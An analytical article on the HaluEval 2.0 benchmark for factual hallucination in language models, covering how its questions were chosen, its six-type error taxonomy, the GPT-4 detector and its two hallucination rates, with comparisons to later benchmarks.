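# HaluEval 2.0: Junyi Li's taxonomy and detection of factual errors in language models

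## What is HaluEval 2.0, and how were its questions chosen?

HaluEval 2.0 is a set of 8,770 questions for measuring how often large language models state things that are false. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This procedure includes no step for checking whether the output is true, so an LLM can produce text that reads plausibly but is false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination.

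The term "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced HaluEval 2.0, defines factuality hallucination as output that conflicts with facts about the world or that nobody can verify. In one of its examples, a model said that Nokia announced its 3510 phone in October 2002, when Nokia had announced it that March. The other kind of error is output that contradicts a text the user has supplied. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, illustrates this with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that has to answer from the document makes this error if it names Paris, even though the Games did take place there. HaluEval 2.0 tests only for factuality hallucination, and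 its questions come without a document.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues want to limit the term to output that conflicts with the user's text or the model's training data, and to treat other false statements as a problem of factuality. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with its training data, so under their definition it is not a hallucination. Li and colleagues would count it as one, since outdated answers are one of their six error types. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects how to read a HaluEval 2.0 score, which measures how far answers depart from the facts, regardless of what the model had a chance to learn.

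### The paper and its predecessor

Junyi Li and six colleagues at Renmin University of China and the Université de Montréal posted the paper in January 2024. It appeared that August in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The question set is part of a larger study in which they also examine why models hallucinate and what reduces hallucination.

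A contributions statement lists what each of the four student authors did. Junyi Li, who is affiliated with both universities, led the project, wrote and revised the full paper, decided the taxonomy of errors, designed the detection approach and the metrics, and hired the human labellers. Jie Chen cleaned and assembled the questions and programmed the detector. Li is therefore more responsible for how HaluEval 2.0 classifies and counts errors than for its questions.

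HaluEval 2.0 takes its name from an earlier benchmark with a different purpose. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can recognise a hallucination. Of its 35,000 samples, 30,000 were built from existing tasks in question answering, dialogue and summarisation, with 10,000 for each. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each correct output and then picked the more plausible one. For example, one question asks which highway gives access to a certain road in Kentucky; the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. The model being tested saw either the true or the false version and had to judge whether it contained a hallucination. Guessing would be right half the time, while ChatGPT was right on 62.59% of the question-answering items and 58.53% of the summaries.

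The other 5,000 samples are general user queries with ChatGPT's answers, which human labellers checked for errors. HaluEval 2.0 reuses the method for picking these queries.

HaluEval 2.0 measures how often a model makes factual errors when it writes its own answers to questions. This is closer to what a user would want to know than the result of a recognition test, where the model has to spot errors that the test's makers planted. It also makes grading much harder, because the errors aren't known in advance and have to be found in free text. Li and colleagues use another model, GPT-4, to find them.

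### Choosing the questions

Li and colleagues extracted what they call fact-intensive questions from six existing datasets. Two medical datasets supplied the biomedicine questions, and the other four each covered a different domain.

| Domain | Source and part used | Questions kept | What one example asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | BioASQ (training set), NFCorpus (all) | 1,535 | Whether the regulation of a bacterial enzyme depends on growth phase |
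| Finance | FiQA-2018 (training set) | 1,125 | How long individuals in the U.S. must keep records |
| Science | SciFact (all) | 1,409 | Whether men are likelier than women to die of pneumonia |
| Education | LearningQ (test set, from TED-Ed) | 1,701 | What innovation Roman numerals used |
| Open domain | HotpotQA (test set) | 3,000 | Some details about Pluto |

Experts wrote the biomedical and scientific questions, which, according to Li and colleagues, need at least high-school knowledge to answer. Questions in the other domains are more open-ended and come mainly from everyday conversation and open websites, though those from HotpotQA draw on facts from Wikipedia. About a third of the 8,770 questions are open-domain, so a single average would be skewed towards that domain. Li and colleagues avoid this by reporting each domain separately.

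Li and colleagues then kept only inputs that end in a question mark. That rule would have removed almost all of SciFact, which consists of scientific claims rather than questions, so they wrote templates for it by hand. One template follows the claim with the question "Can you provide some explanations to this statement?"

Asking a model to explain a claim encourages it to go along with the claim even when it is false, a side effect of this wording that Li and colleagues do not discuss. SciFact is meant for testing whether systems can verify claims, and some of its claims are false. Other questions in the paper are more neutral and ask whether the model agrees with a claim or how valid it is. Some of the errors in the science domain may therefore come from a model's readiness to accept what the user asserts, rather than from not knowing the science.

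Finally, Li and colleagues filtered the questions for difficulty. They had ChatGPT answer each one three times, measured how similar the answers were, and kept the question only if the similarity fell below a threshold.

The measure is BERTScore, a way of comparing two texts by meaning instead of by exact wording. It relies on BERT, an older language model from Google, which turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Tokens that mean similar things in context get similar numbers. For every token in the first text, BERTScore finds the closest match in the second and averages the closeness of these matches. It then does the same from the second text to the first, and the usual version of the score, F, is the harmonic mean of the two averages. Near-identical texts score close to 1. Three answers a₁, a₂ and a₃ form three pairs, so the average similarity for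 a question q is

s(q) = [F(a₁, a₂) + F(a₁, a₃) + F(a₂, a₃)] / 3

and q stays in the set if s(q) is below the threshold.

Li and colleagues don't give a value for that threshold in the January 2024 text or say whether it was the same in every domain. SciFact contains 1,409 claims, and HaluEval 2.0 has the same number of science questions, which suggests that the filter removed nothing there. The open domain has a round 3,000 questions, which looks more like taking a fixed number from the bottom of a ranking than applying a cut-off. Li and colleagues do describe these questions as the most difficult ones in HotpotQA. If both readings are right, selection was much stricter in some of the five domains than in others, and a higher hallucination rate in the open domain than in science partly reflects that difference.

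### What the similarity filter does to the results

The filter is based on the idea that a model will tend to repeat the same answer if it has learned a fact, but will give a different answer each time if it is making one up. Li and colleagues gave this reason in the 2023 paper, citing earlier work in which hallucinations tended to appear in answers that diverge or conflict.

The heuristic is sensible, but BERTScore is an imprecise way to apply it. Two long answers that differ only in a date will score as very similar, although at least one must be wrong. But three correct answers to a broad question can score as dissimilar because each covers different aspects of the subject. So the filter favours questions that allow varied answers, and only some of that variation is factual disagreement.

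The filter tends to exclude questions on which ChatGPT makes the same error every time. If the training data contain a popular misconception, or a wrong date that many websites have copied from one another, the model may give the same false answer three times. The filter then drops the question because the answers are alike. These are arguably the errors a user is least likely to catch, since asking again brings the same reply. HaluEval 2.0 will still contain some of them, because a kept question can have a stable error inside otherwise varied answers.

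The filter also raises hallucination rates by design. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages "might significantly exceed the actual rate in overall use", and Bang and colleagues warn that the set may overstate how common hallucination is. Neither group estimates by how much.

For the 2023 benchmark, Li and colleagues started with about 52,000 queries and kept the 5,000 with the least similar answers. Three labellers checked ChatGPT's answer to each of these and, by majority vote, found hallucinations in 977, or 19.5%. Nobody labelled the discarded queries. ChatGPT's rate over the full collection presumably lies between just under 2%, if it would have answered all the discarded queries without a hallucination, and about 19.5%, if the filter made no difference. The labels cannot narrow that range, but they do show that low similarity is a weak sign of error for any single query,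 since the labellers found no hallucination in four in five of the answers they checked.

HaluEval 2.0 contains a rough test of how much the selection of questions affects the measured error rate. For human annotation and most of their later experiments, Li and colleagues used a test subset of 1,000 questions, about 200 per domain, which they chose by the same similarity score. They don't say that these are the lowest-scoring questions, but the results suggest it. The detector judged at least one statement false in 14.66% of ChatGPT's answers on the full biomedical set, and in 48.75% on the biomedical part of the subset. Some of this difference may come from changes in prompts or settings between the two runs. But since the rate differed threefold for the same model in the same domain, I would not read either number as ChatGPT's error rate on medical questions in general.

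The selection also depends on ChatGPT as it was around 2023. The questions are those on which it gave varying answers, and other models may not vary on the same ones. In biomedicine, moving from the full set to the subset raised ChatGPT's hallucination rate by 34 percentage points, that of Vicuna 7B (a small open model) by 20, and that of Llama 2-Chat 7B (a small model from Meta) by 10. This is what one would expect if the filter had found ChatGPT's weak spots in particular, but in finance and science Vicuna's rate rose by more than ChatGPT's. Comparisons between models on HaluEval 2.0 are probably tilted somewhat against ChatGPT, yet it still had the lowest share of faulty answers in three of the five domains. The filter does not guarantee that the questions are hard for models released since.

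### Leakage and the HalluLens assessment

The older a benchmark is, the more likely its questions and answers have leaked into training data, because developers train models on text from the public web, where benchmarks are also published. A good score may then show only that the model has seen the material before. Bang and colleagues rate HaluEval 2.0 "Low" for robustness against such leakage. They give it a pass on their other three criteria: real-world applicability, stable results that still separate the models, and reproducibility. They class its difficulty as medium.

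The low rating seems fair, although it is based on the set being fixed and public, not on a measurement of how much has leaked. The source datasets were public before HaluEval 2.0 existed, and the BioASQ and FiQA-2018 questions come from the portions meant for training. Li and colleagues kept the 1,000 questions in the test subset for evaluation and used the others as prompts for training two models to hallucinate less. To avoid leakage, Bang and colleagues generate new questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation, 5,000 at a time in their short-answer task, so there is no fixed list to memorise.

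In an appendix, Bang and colleagues mistakenly describe HaluEval 2.0's evaluator as a model trained on the human labels from the first HaluEval. Li and colleagues in fact prompted GPT-4 and trained no detector of their own. The mistake does not affect the leakage rating, which concerns the questions. Bang and colleagues also argue that a benchmark of this kind could test for hallucination in their narrower sense if it measured refusals and if its questions covered only what models have plausibly seen in training. The second condition would be difficult to meet with the present questions, because Li and colleagues chose ones that ChatGPT answered inconsistently, and a model can be inconsistent about a fact either because it never saw the fact in training or because it did not retain it.

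## What kinds of factual error does the taxonomy distinguish?

Li and colleagues divide factuality hallucination into six types, each shown here with one of their own examples.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity error | The answer names the wrong person, date, place or object | Nokia announced its 3510 phone in October 2002 (it was March) |
| Relation error | The answer misstates how two things relate, such as which is larger or came first | The human body contains more calcium than oxygen |
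| Incompleteness | The answer leaves out part of a list or a set of facts | Eight book titles on social cognitive theory, when the user asked for ten |
| Outdatedness | The answer was once true but no longer is | The US president is Donald Trump (during Joe Biden's term) |
| Overclaim | The answer goes further than the known facts | "The only way to lose weight is to exercise" |
| Unverifiability | No available source can confirm or refute the answer | A book called *Cognitive Foundations of Social Behavior*, which nobody can trace |

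Li and colleagues present these as the most frequent types of hallucination and say that no list could cover every kind. Counts of each type would be needed to support the claim about frequency. Human labellers assigned types to the errors they found in ChatGPT's answers to the test subset, but in describing that work, Li and colleagues report only how often the labellers agreed with the detector. A reader can't tell from this whether wrong dates are more common than untraceable books.

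Some errors elsewhere in the paper are harder to classify than the ones in the table. In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed a single word in a ChatGPT answer, turning advice to keep tax records for "at least seven years" into "at most seven years". When they had ChatGPT continue from there, it justified the new version. Every entity in the altered sentence is right. Relation error is the closest category because "at most" expresses a quantitative relation, but the category is defined as covering relations between entities, and a limit on a number of years is not quite that.

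### Where the types overlap

The six types describe different aspects of an error, so one answer can belong to several types. Entity errors, relation errors and overclaims concern what is wrong in a statement, and outdatedness concerns why it is wrong. Unverifiability concerns whether the available evidence can confirm a statement, and incompleteness concerns what the answer leaves out. Li and colleagues use the same list of books to illustrate both incompleteness and unverifiability. The list is incomplete because it stops at eight titles, and unverifiable because they could find no trace of the eighth.

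That overlap does little harm, since one label applies to the list and the other to a single title. Overlap matters more when two labels fit the same statement. An answer that names Trump as president during Biden's term is an entity error, because it names the wrong person, and it is also out of date. The sentence about losing weight overclaims, but it also misstates the relation between exercise and weight and leaves out diet. The definitions include no rule for which label takes priority, so two careful labellers could agree that a statement is false and still assign it to different types. Any count by type would therefore partly reflect the labellers' convention.

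The type of error can also depend on how a question is worded. When asked which musician was born first, Aaron Gillespie or Nathan Leone, a model picked Gillespie. Li and colleagues class this as a relation error. If the user had asked for Gillespie's year of birth, the same gap in knowledge could have produced a wrong date, which is an entity error.

Several of the second examples that Li and colleagues give for each type fit their definitions poorly:

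- **Incompleteness.** One answer states that an ecosystem consists of non-living matter and energy, producers and consumers. This omits decomposers such as fungi, so it is false if "consists of" introduces a full list. The eight book titles are different. All eight could be real, in which case the answer contains nothing false and has only failed to follow an instruction.
- **Outdatedness.** Asked who won the 2022 football World Cup, a model described France's 4–2 victory, which happened in the 2018 final. The model may have fallen back on the latest final in its training data. But Argentina won in 2022, so the answer to that question was never true, and the definition requires that it once was.
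- **Unverifiability.** One answer reports that the World Health Organization links excess weight to kidney cancer. The organisation's own cancer agency has published that conclusion. Whether a claim counts as unverifiable depends on how hard someone looks.

A simpler division avoids most of these overlaps. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Lei Huang and colleagues, 2023) splits factuality hallucination into contradiction and fabrication. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic detection, adopts this split. It classes a claim as a contradiction if established knowledge can directly refute it, and as a fabrication if the claim has no basis that anyone can check. Entity errors, relation errors and outdated answers are then contradictions, and the untraceable book is a fabrication. An overclaim could be either. Evidence refutes the sentence about losing weight,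 but there may not yet be any evidence against a claim that only goes further than the research supports. The short book list fits neither category, which is reasonable if it is not a factual error.

The simpler scheme loses some detail. It counts both a wrong launch date and a former president named as the current one as contradictions, though more recent training data might fix only the second. The six types work better as a checklist for labellers than as a classification that puts each error in exactly one category.

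### Outdated answers and the meaning of "hallucination"

The presidential example is now out of date. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the answer that Li and colleagues marked as an error in 2024 became correct again without any change to the model. A model trained on 2023 data that names Biden now makes the error, so labels of this kind mean little without the date they were assigned.

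Outdatedness is also the category where the disagreement over definitions matters most, because Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly and exclude outdated answers. One of their reasons is that judging factuality requires a reference outside the model, and people may dispute what that reference should be. Consistency with the training data and the user's text, by contrast, can be judged against the model's own inputs. By the same reasoning, they do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if something in the training data supports it.

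Their other reason for separating hallucinations from outdated answers is that the two need different fixes. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but its knowledge will be just as outdated. Correcting an outdated answer takes new information, which a developer can supply by having the model look up documents before it answers. A single score for both problems would not show which one a change had improved.

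The argument for the wider usage is that a wrong answer about who is president misleads the reader, whether the model invented the name or learned it from a newspaper that was accurate at the time. Outsiders can also check an answer against the facts, but usually not against the training data, because most leading developers do not publish it. Bang and colleagues get around this by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, the source of their questions. They also ask about things that do not exist, since no training data could support an answer describing them. Both solutions are sensible, but they limit the test to questions where the assumption is safe.

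The wider definition is the better choice for a benchmark meant to measure how often answers are wrong, though it loses information about causes. The outdatedness type could in principle restore some of that information, because anyone who prefers the narrower definition could subtract the outdated answers from the total. That would require a count by type, which the automatic detector does not produce.

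### Which types the detector can register

In the automatic procedure, GPT-4 lists the factual statements in an answer and labels each one True, False or Unknown, but does not assign error types. Li and colleagues count only the False statements as hallucinations. The scoring therefore doesn't use the taxonomy, though some types of error are much more likely than others to affect the scores.

The procedure is best suited to entity and relation errors. "Nokia announced the 3510 in October 2002" is a self-contained claim, and GPT-4 can reject it if it has learned the right date. The procedure can detect an overclaim only if GPT-4 keeps the exaggerated wording. If GPT-4 shortens "the only way to lose weight is to exercise" to "exercise helps people lose weight", it then judges a claim that no longer contains the error. GPT-4 has no basis for rejecting an outdated answer if its training data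 end before the event that made the answer obsolete.

Incomplete answers mostly go undetected. When two book titles are missing, GPT-4 has no statement about them to check, although it could reject the sentence about ecosystems if it treats the list as exhaustive. Unverifiable claims also go undetected whenever GPT-4 labels them Unknown, an option the procedure gives it. GPT-4 may sometimes label an invented book False, but this isn't guaranteed.

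Li and colleagues define factuality hallucination to include claims that nobody can verify, but they exclude claims that GPT-4 cannot verify from their hallucination rates. A model that invents untraceable references could therefore score better than one that gets real dates slightly wrong, even though a student or a doctor might find the invented references more harmful.

Li and colleagues say they count only False statements as errors so that they can be confident in the judgement. Leaving out Unknown statements makes sense because GPT-4 may give that label to true statements it can't confirm, and counting these as errors would penalise a model for correctly stating obscure facts. The resulting error rates measure roughly what Huang and colleagues call contradiction, and the detector's labels fit Huang and colleagues' two-way split better than they fit the six types.

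The detector counts false statements without recording their types, which also limits what the paper's other experiments can show. When Li and colleagues added web search results to ChatGPT's prompt, the share of its biomedical answers with at least one false statement fell by about half on the test subset, to 23.98%. The counts don't show whether search helped more with outdated facts and obscure names than with overclaims, as one might expect.

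### Later attempts to classify errors automatically

Xu and colleagues trained a model to do what the HaluEval 2.0 detector does not: name the type of an error, mark the words that contain it and write a correction. Their taxonomy has 11 types. Seven concern faithfulness, meaning agreement with the user's instructions and text and within the answer itself. One of these covers answers of the wrong length or format, which is where a list of eight titles instead of ten would go. The other four are factual:

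- a *factual recall error* is a single wrong fact, much like an entity error;
- a *factual inference error* mixes up facts, for instance by confusing two events or reversing cause and effect;
- a *fabricated entity* is a person, object or concept that does not exist;
- a *fictional attribution* is an uncheckable claim about something that does exist, such as an invented quotation.

The last two divide up what Li and colleagues call unverifiability. No type is reserved for outdated answers or overclaims.

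To get enough training examples, Xu and colleagues took correct outputs from existing datasets and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, insert an error of a given type into each. GPT-4o then checked the results, and 82.3% passed. Adding correct samples brought the total to about 90,000, which they used to train versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They also built a test set of 2,248 samples, half of them correct. Two of the researchers checked each inserted error and kept it only if both agreed it matched its type.

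The largest version, HAD-14B, had a reported accuracy of 89.10% in detecting whether a sample contained a hallucination and 83.05% in classifying the type, with "no hallucination" as one possible answer. GPT-4o, given descriptions of the types and two examples, scored 63.08% and 40.30%. The comparison favours HAD-14B because it was trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test.

The breakdown by type implies 1,714 correct labels out of 2,248, or 76%, which does not match the headline figure of 83%. HAD-14B did worst on the two types that contradict known facts. It correctly identified 21 of 66 factual recall errors and 9 of 54 factual inference errors, and often labelled the rest as containing no hallucination. Its F1 scores for these types, which combine the share of errors found with the share of labels that were right, were 35.90 and 26.87 out of 100, compared with 81.48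 for fabricated entities.

Xu and colleagues attribute the missed errors mainly to a lack of background knowledge, and a further test partly supports this explanation. When they added a relevant Wikipedia passage to the input, the F1 score for factual inference errors nearly doubled, to 52.17, but the score for recall errors rose only to 37.84. The score for fabricated entities rose to 97.99. A small model may learn to recognize how GPT-4o writes invented names without knowing much about the world, but it can't catch a wrong date unless it has the correct date.

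The method also assumes one error per text, while real answers often contain several, and inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make unprompted. The first HaluEval includes answers that ChatGPT wrote to general user queries without being told to make mistakes. HAD-14B scored 79.94% at judging whether these answers contained a hallucination, slightly below GPT-4o's 81.30%. Human labellers had found no hallucination in about four in five of them, so a detector that labelled every answer correct would do about as well. The work, which Xu and colleagues published in the industry track of ACL in July 2026, shows that a model can sort inserted errors by type, but it is least accurate on wrong facts, which make up most of the errors that HaluEval 2.0 counts.

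Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, classify factual errors by how confident the model was when it made them. They measure confidence by how often the model repeats an answer when asked the same question again. They call a false answer an "overconfident" hallucination if the model keeps repeating it, and an "unaware" one if the model's answers vary. To avoid asking each question many times, they train a classifier to predict the model's confidence from its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The classifier requires access to these hidden states, which outsiders do not have for ChatGPT or Claude.

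A model can be confident or unsure when it makes any of Li's six types of error, such as giving a wrong date, naming a former president as the current one or inventing a book. HaluEval 2.0's similarity filter tends to screen out ChatGPT's overconfident errors.

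## How does the detection method turn an answer into a hallucination rate?

The detector first uses GPT-4 to list the statements in an answer, a step Li and colleagues call fact extraction. GPT-4 then labels each statement, which they call fact judgement. They calculate two rates from the labels, one based on how many statements are false and the other on how many answers contain a false statement.

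### Extracting the statements

Much of a typical answer makes no factual claim. It may restate the question or advise the user to see a doctor. To remove this text, Li and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to list only statements that someone could prove true or false, with several examples in the prompt. If the answer contains no such statement, GPT-4 may reply "NO FACTS". Their example is an answer that says only that the model doesn't have enough knowledge. Because they prompted GPT-4, they didn't have to label data and train a separate extraction model.

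How finely GPT-4 divides the text affects the number of statements, and therefore the share that are false. In the answer with the wrong launch date for the Nokia 3510, the second sentence describes the phone as popular and mentions a compact design, a colour display and customisable covers. If only the date is wrong, half of the statements are false when GPT-4 treats each of the two sentences as one statement, but one in five is false when it splits the second sentence into four.

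Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) limited this variation by capping each claim at 15 words in *FacTool*, an earlier detection system that Li and colleagues cite as a model for theirs. Chern and colleagues also tested extraction separately, comparing the claims that GPT-4 extracted from 100 summaries with claims that people had written. The two sets averaged 0.79 out of 1 on a measure of shared words. But a high average can hide the loss of a single important word, such as the "only" in "the only way to lose weight".

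Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, warn that inaccurate or incomplete claims at this stage compromise the fact-check that follows. *VeriFact* (2025) presents a test set built from answers where existing methods often produced incomplete facts or missed relations between facts. Annotators had to add the missing context and the facts that the extractor had left out. If GPT-4 leaves out a false statement during extraction, the HaluEval 2.0 detector never judges it.

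An answer's formatting can also disrupt claim extraction. FActScore, a 2023 metric that also breaks answers into claims, normally splits the text into sentences first. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), a study of models that answer product questions, found that this produced fragmented or nonsensical claims from answers with lists and headings. The researchers fixed the problem by extracting claims from the whole answer at once, as Li and colleagues also describe doing.

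### Judging the statements together

GPT-4 receives the full list of statements and labels them all from its own knowledge, without searching the web. Li and colleagues had it judge the statements together because some provide the background or conditions for others. For example, one statement might limit the answer to individual taxpayers in the U.S., and a second might recommend keeping records for seven years. On its own, the second statement could be right in one country and wrong in another.

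In FacTool, Chern and colleagues check each claim separately. For a general-knowledge answer, ChatGPT or GPT-4 turns every claim into two search queries, the system collects Google results, and the model uses them to label the claim True or False. Some claims depend on earlier statements, and FacTool partly handles this by having ChatGPT replace unclear pronouns when it extracts the claims. For example, "He was 24 at the time" becomes a claim about a named person and event. This works well for pronouns, but a condition stated two sentences earlier is easier to lose.

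The other method Li and colleagues contrast with theirs has a different purpose. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) has a model correct its own answer before showing it to the user. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and then revises the draft. In one example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list.

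Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of having Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, answer the test questions. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt that also contained the draft. In the separate version, the model answered each question in its own prompt, without the draft. On biographies, the joint version scored 60.8 on FActScore and the separate version scored 63.7.

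Most of that kind of gain may come from hiding the draft, not from keeping the questions apart. On two tasks that asked for lists, they also tried a version that answered all the questions in one prompt but left out the draft:

| Method | Share of correct items, first list task | Share of correct items, second list task |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, with the draft | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Questions together, without the draft | 0.36 | 0.21 |
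| Questions separate, without the draft | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The HaluEval 2.0 detector cannot hide the claims this way, since GPT-4 has to read a statement to label it. The risk of copying is probably smaller than in these experiments, because GPT-4 is usually judging another model's answer. But Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that open questions worked better than yes/no questions, and in their examples ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim whether or not it was true. Labelling a statement True or False is closer to a yes/no question.

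Judging statements together also means that one mistake can affect other labels. Suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty, then the signatory's age and the name of the head of government in that year. If GPT-4 marks the year as correct, it may also mark the other two statements as correct because they are consistent with it. GPT-4 also writes its labels one after another, predicting each partly from the ones before it. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect in ChatGPT, which kept building on an error once it was in the text.

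Two recent studies measured what happens when a model judges several things in one prompt, though neither used GPT-4. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) put the same 2,000 unrelated items into different random batches of 25. For five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), this changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers. Any small edit to the prompt would have changed some decisions, but reshuffling the batches changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more of them than rewording the instruction or renaming the items did. Agreement with human labels hardly changed. If GPT-4 behaves similarly, a hallucination rate averaged over a thousand answers could be stable even if many individual labels change with the batch.

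*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) is less reassuring about averages. It tested models by having them judge one piece of text against several criteria, which is closer to judging linked statements. Putting all the criteria in a single prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller of the two judges more likely to answer True, which in HaluEval 2.0 would lower the hallucination rate. The stronger judge was less affected, so the effect on GPT-4 may be small. Li and colleagues could have tested both ways of judging against their human labels for about 1,000 answers, but they report no such comparison.

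The lack of a search step probably matters more. Chern and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 233 claims from ChatGPT's answers, 56 of which they had labelled false. Judging from their reported scores, GPT-4 accepted 22 of the 56 when it relied on its own knowledge and 11 when it had search results. A method can use search and still judge claims jointly. *VeriFastScore* (2025) extracts and checks all of an answer's claims in one pass, with web evidence in the prompt.

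### Calculating the two rates

For answer i, let mᵢ be the number of statements that GPT-4 extracts and fᵢ the number it labels False. With n answers in a domain, the micro hallucination rate is

MiHR = (1/n) × (f₁/m₁ + f₂/m₂ + … + fₙ/mₙ)

and the macro hallucination rate is

MaHR = (number of answers with fᵢ ≥ 1) / n.

Here is an invented example with three answers:

| Answer | Statements | Judged false | Share false |
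|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 100% |

MiHR is 41.7%, the average of the last column. MaHR is 66.7%, because two of the three answers contain a false statement. Pooling all the statements would give 27.3%, since 3 of the 11 are false. MiHR is higher because it gives every answer equal weight, so the two false statements in the short answer C count for more than they would in a long one.

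The names are confusing to readers who know the standard machine learning terms, because MiHR is a macro-average in those terms. A macro-average takes the mean over groups, whereas a micro-average pools all the items.

Statements labelled Unknown count towards an answer's total number of statements (mᵢ) but not its number of false ones (fᵢ). If an answer has one true and one false statement, its share of false statements is 50%. Adding two statements that GPT-4 can't verify lowers that share to 25% without making the answer more accurate. MaHR stays the same because the answer still contains a false statement.

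### What the rates were in 2024

Li and colleagues ran eleven models on the full question set. All date from 2022 or 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentages for six of the models in two of the five domains.

| Model | Biomedicine MaHR | Biomedicine MiHR | Open domain MaHR | Open domain MiHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 14.66 | 3.64 | 47.19 | 13.21 |
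| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 28.76 | 7.23 | 39.18 | 12.62 |
| Text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 34.88 | 15.07 | 44.51 | 25.93 |
| Vicuna 13B (open) | 50.59 | 17.55 | 65.43 | 29.15 |
| Alpaca 7B (open) | 53.52 | 24.42 | 65.65 | 29.57 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B (Meta, open) | 58.71 | 20.38 | 80.99 | 32.64 |

The open models generally did worse than the commercial ones. Open-domain questions produced some of the highest rates, partly because of how Li and colleagues selected them. Larger models consistently hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same family, though Li and colleagues somewhat overstate the difference by saying "much" less. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered MaHR by 1.3 to 6.1 percentage points in the Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat families, depending on the domain.

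Claude 2 has the lowest MaHR in the open domain, but Li and colleagues mark this result with an asterisk because the model refused so many of the questions that few valid answers remained.

### How refusals affect the rates

A refusal with no factual statements has fᵢ = 0 and mᵢ = 0, so its term in the MiHR formula is 0/0, which is undefined. If a fourth answer in the invented example is a refusal, leaving it out keeps MiHR at 41.7% and MaHR at 66.7%, while counting it as an answer with no false statements lowers them to 31.3% and 50%. Counting refusals this way means a model can lower its rates by refusing, and a model that refused every question would score 0% on both measures.

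The January 2024 text gives no rule for counting refusals. It defines n as the total number of samples in a domain, which would include them, but the published percentages don't fit that definition. With 3,000 open-domain answers, 1,415 faulty ones would give a MaHR of 47.17%, and 1,416 would give 47.20%. ChatGPT's published figure is 47.19%, which no whole number of faulty answers out of 3,000 can produce. The same is true of the figures for eight of the eleven models in that domain, so Li and colleagues seem to have left some answers out.

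Refusals are the most likely explanation for the missing answers. If Claude 2's 39.18% were a share of all 3,000 questions, the model would have given at least 1,170 answers containing a false statement, which is hard to reconcile with "a very limited number of valid responses". Failed requests or unreadable GPT-4 output could also explain some of the missing answers.

Leaving out refusals does not make the comparison fair, because Claude 2 may have answered mainly questions it was likely to get right, while ChatGPT also attempted harder ones. Li and colleagues don't report how many questions each model answered or the models' rates on questions that both answered, and a reader would need one of these to compare them.

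*Winning Big with Small Models* encountered the same problem when it found FActScore unsuitable for "I don't know" answers, and it also used human ratings. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later factuality benchmark, is stricter. For questions about a supplied document, it counts an answer as inaccurate if it doesn't adequately address the request. Applying that rule to the refusal in the invented example would raise MaHR to 75%. The rule is reasonable for measuring usefulness, but counting refusals in a hallucination rate would be odd because a refusal is not a false statement. Reporting the share of refusals next to the hallucination rate keeps the two separate.

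### How answer length affects the rates

An answer with more statements has more chances to contain a false one. If each statement has a probability p of being false, independently of the others, an answer with m statements contains at least one false statement with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If each statement independently has a p = 5% chance of being hallucinated, an answer with three statements has a 14% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and an answer with ten has a 40% chance. The expected MiHR is 5% in both cases, so a model that gives fuller answers can have a much higher MaHR than a terse one that is equally accurate on each statement.

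Real errors are not independent, which weakens the effect. Chern and colleagues labelled a set of ChatGPT answers in which 24% of claims were false and the average answer had between four and five claims. If the errors were independent and every answer had the average length, about 72% of answers would contain at least one error, but only 54% did. Differences in length explain some of that gap. The rest suggests that errors cluster in certain answers, as they would if a model is more accurate on some subjects than others.

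The two rates can rank the same models differently. In biomedicine, Alpaca 7B has a lower MaHR than Llama 2-Chat 7B (53.52% vs. 58.71%) but a higher MiHR (24.42% vs. 20.38%). Li and colleagues explain that some models write shorter answers with fewer facts, which leaves less room for error but gives the user less information. The contrast is greater in the open domain, where text-davinci-002 has a slightly lower MaHR than ChatGPT but nearly twice its MiHR.

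Dividing MiHR by MaHR gives the average share of false statements in the answers that contain any. For these open-domain answers, this share is 28% for ChatGPT and 58% for text-davinci-002.

This calculation also affects how to interpret some of the paper's later results. Web search results halved ChatGPT's MaHR on the biomedical part of the test subset, but its MiHR fell only from 14.03% to 12.18%, so the average share of false statements in a faulty answer rose from 29% to 51%. In finance, ChatGPT's MaHR fell with search while its MiHR rose. Either shorter answers or a change in which answers were left out would produce this pattern. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, both rates fell in all five domains, which is stronger evidence that search helped.

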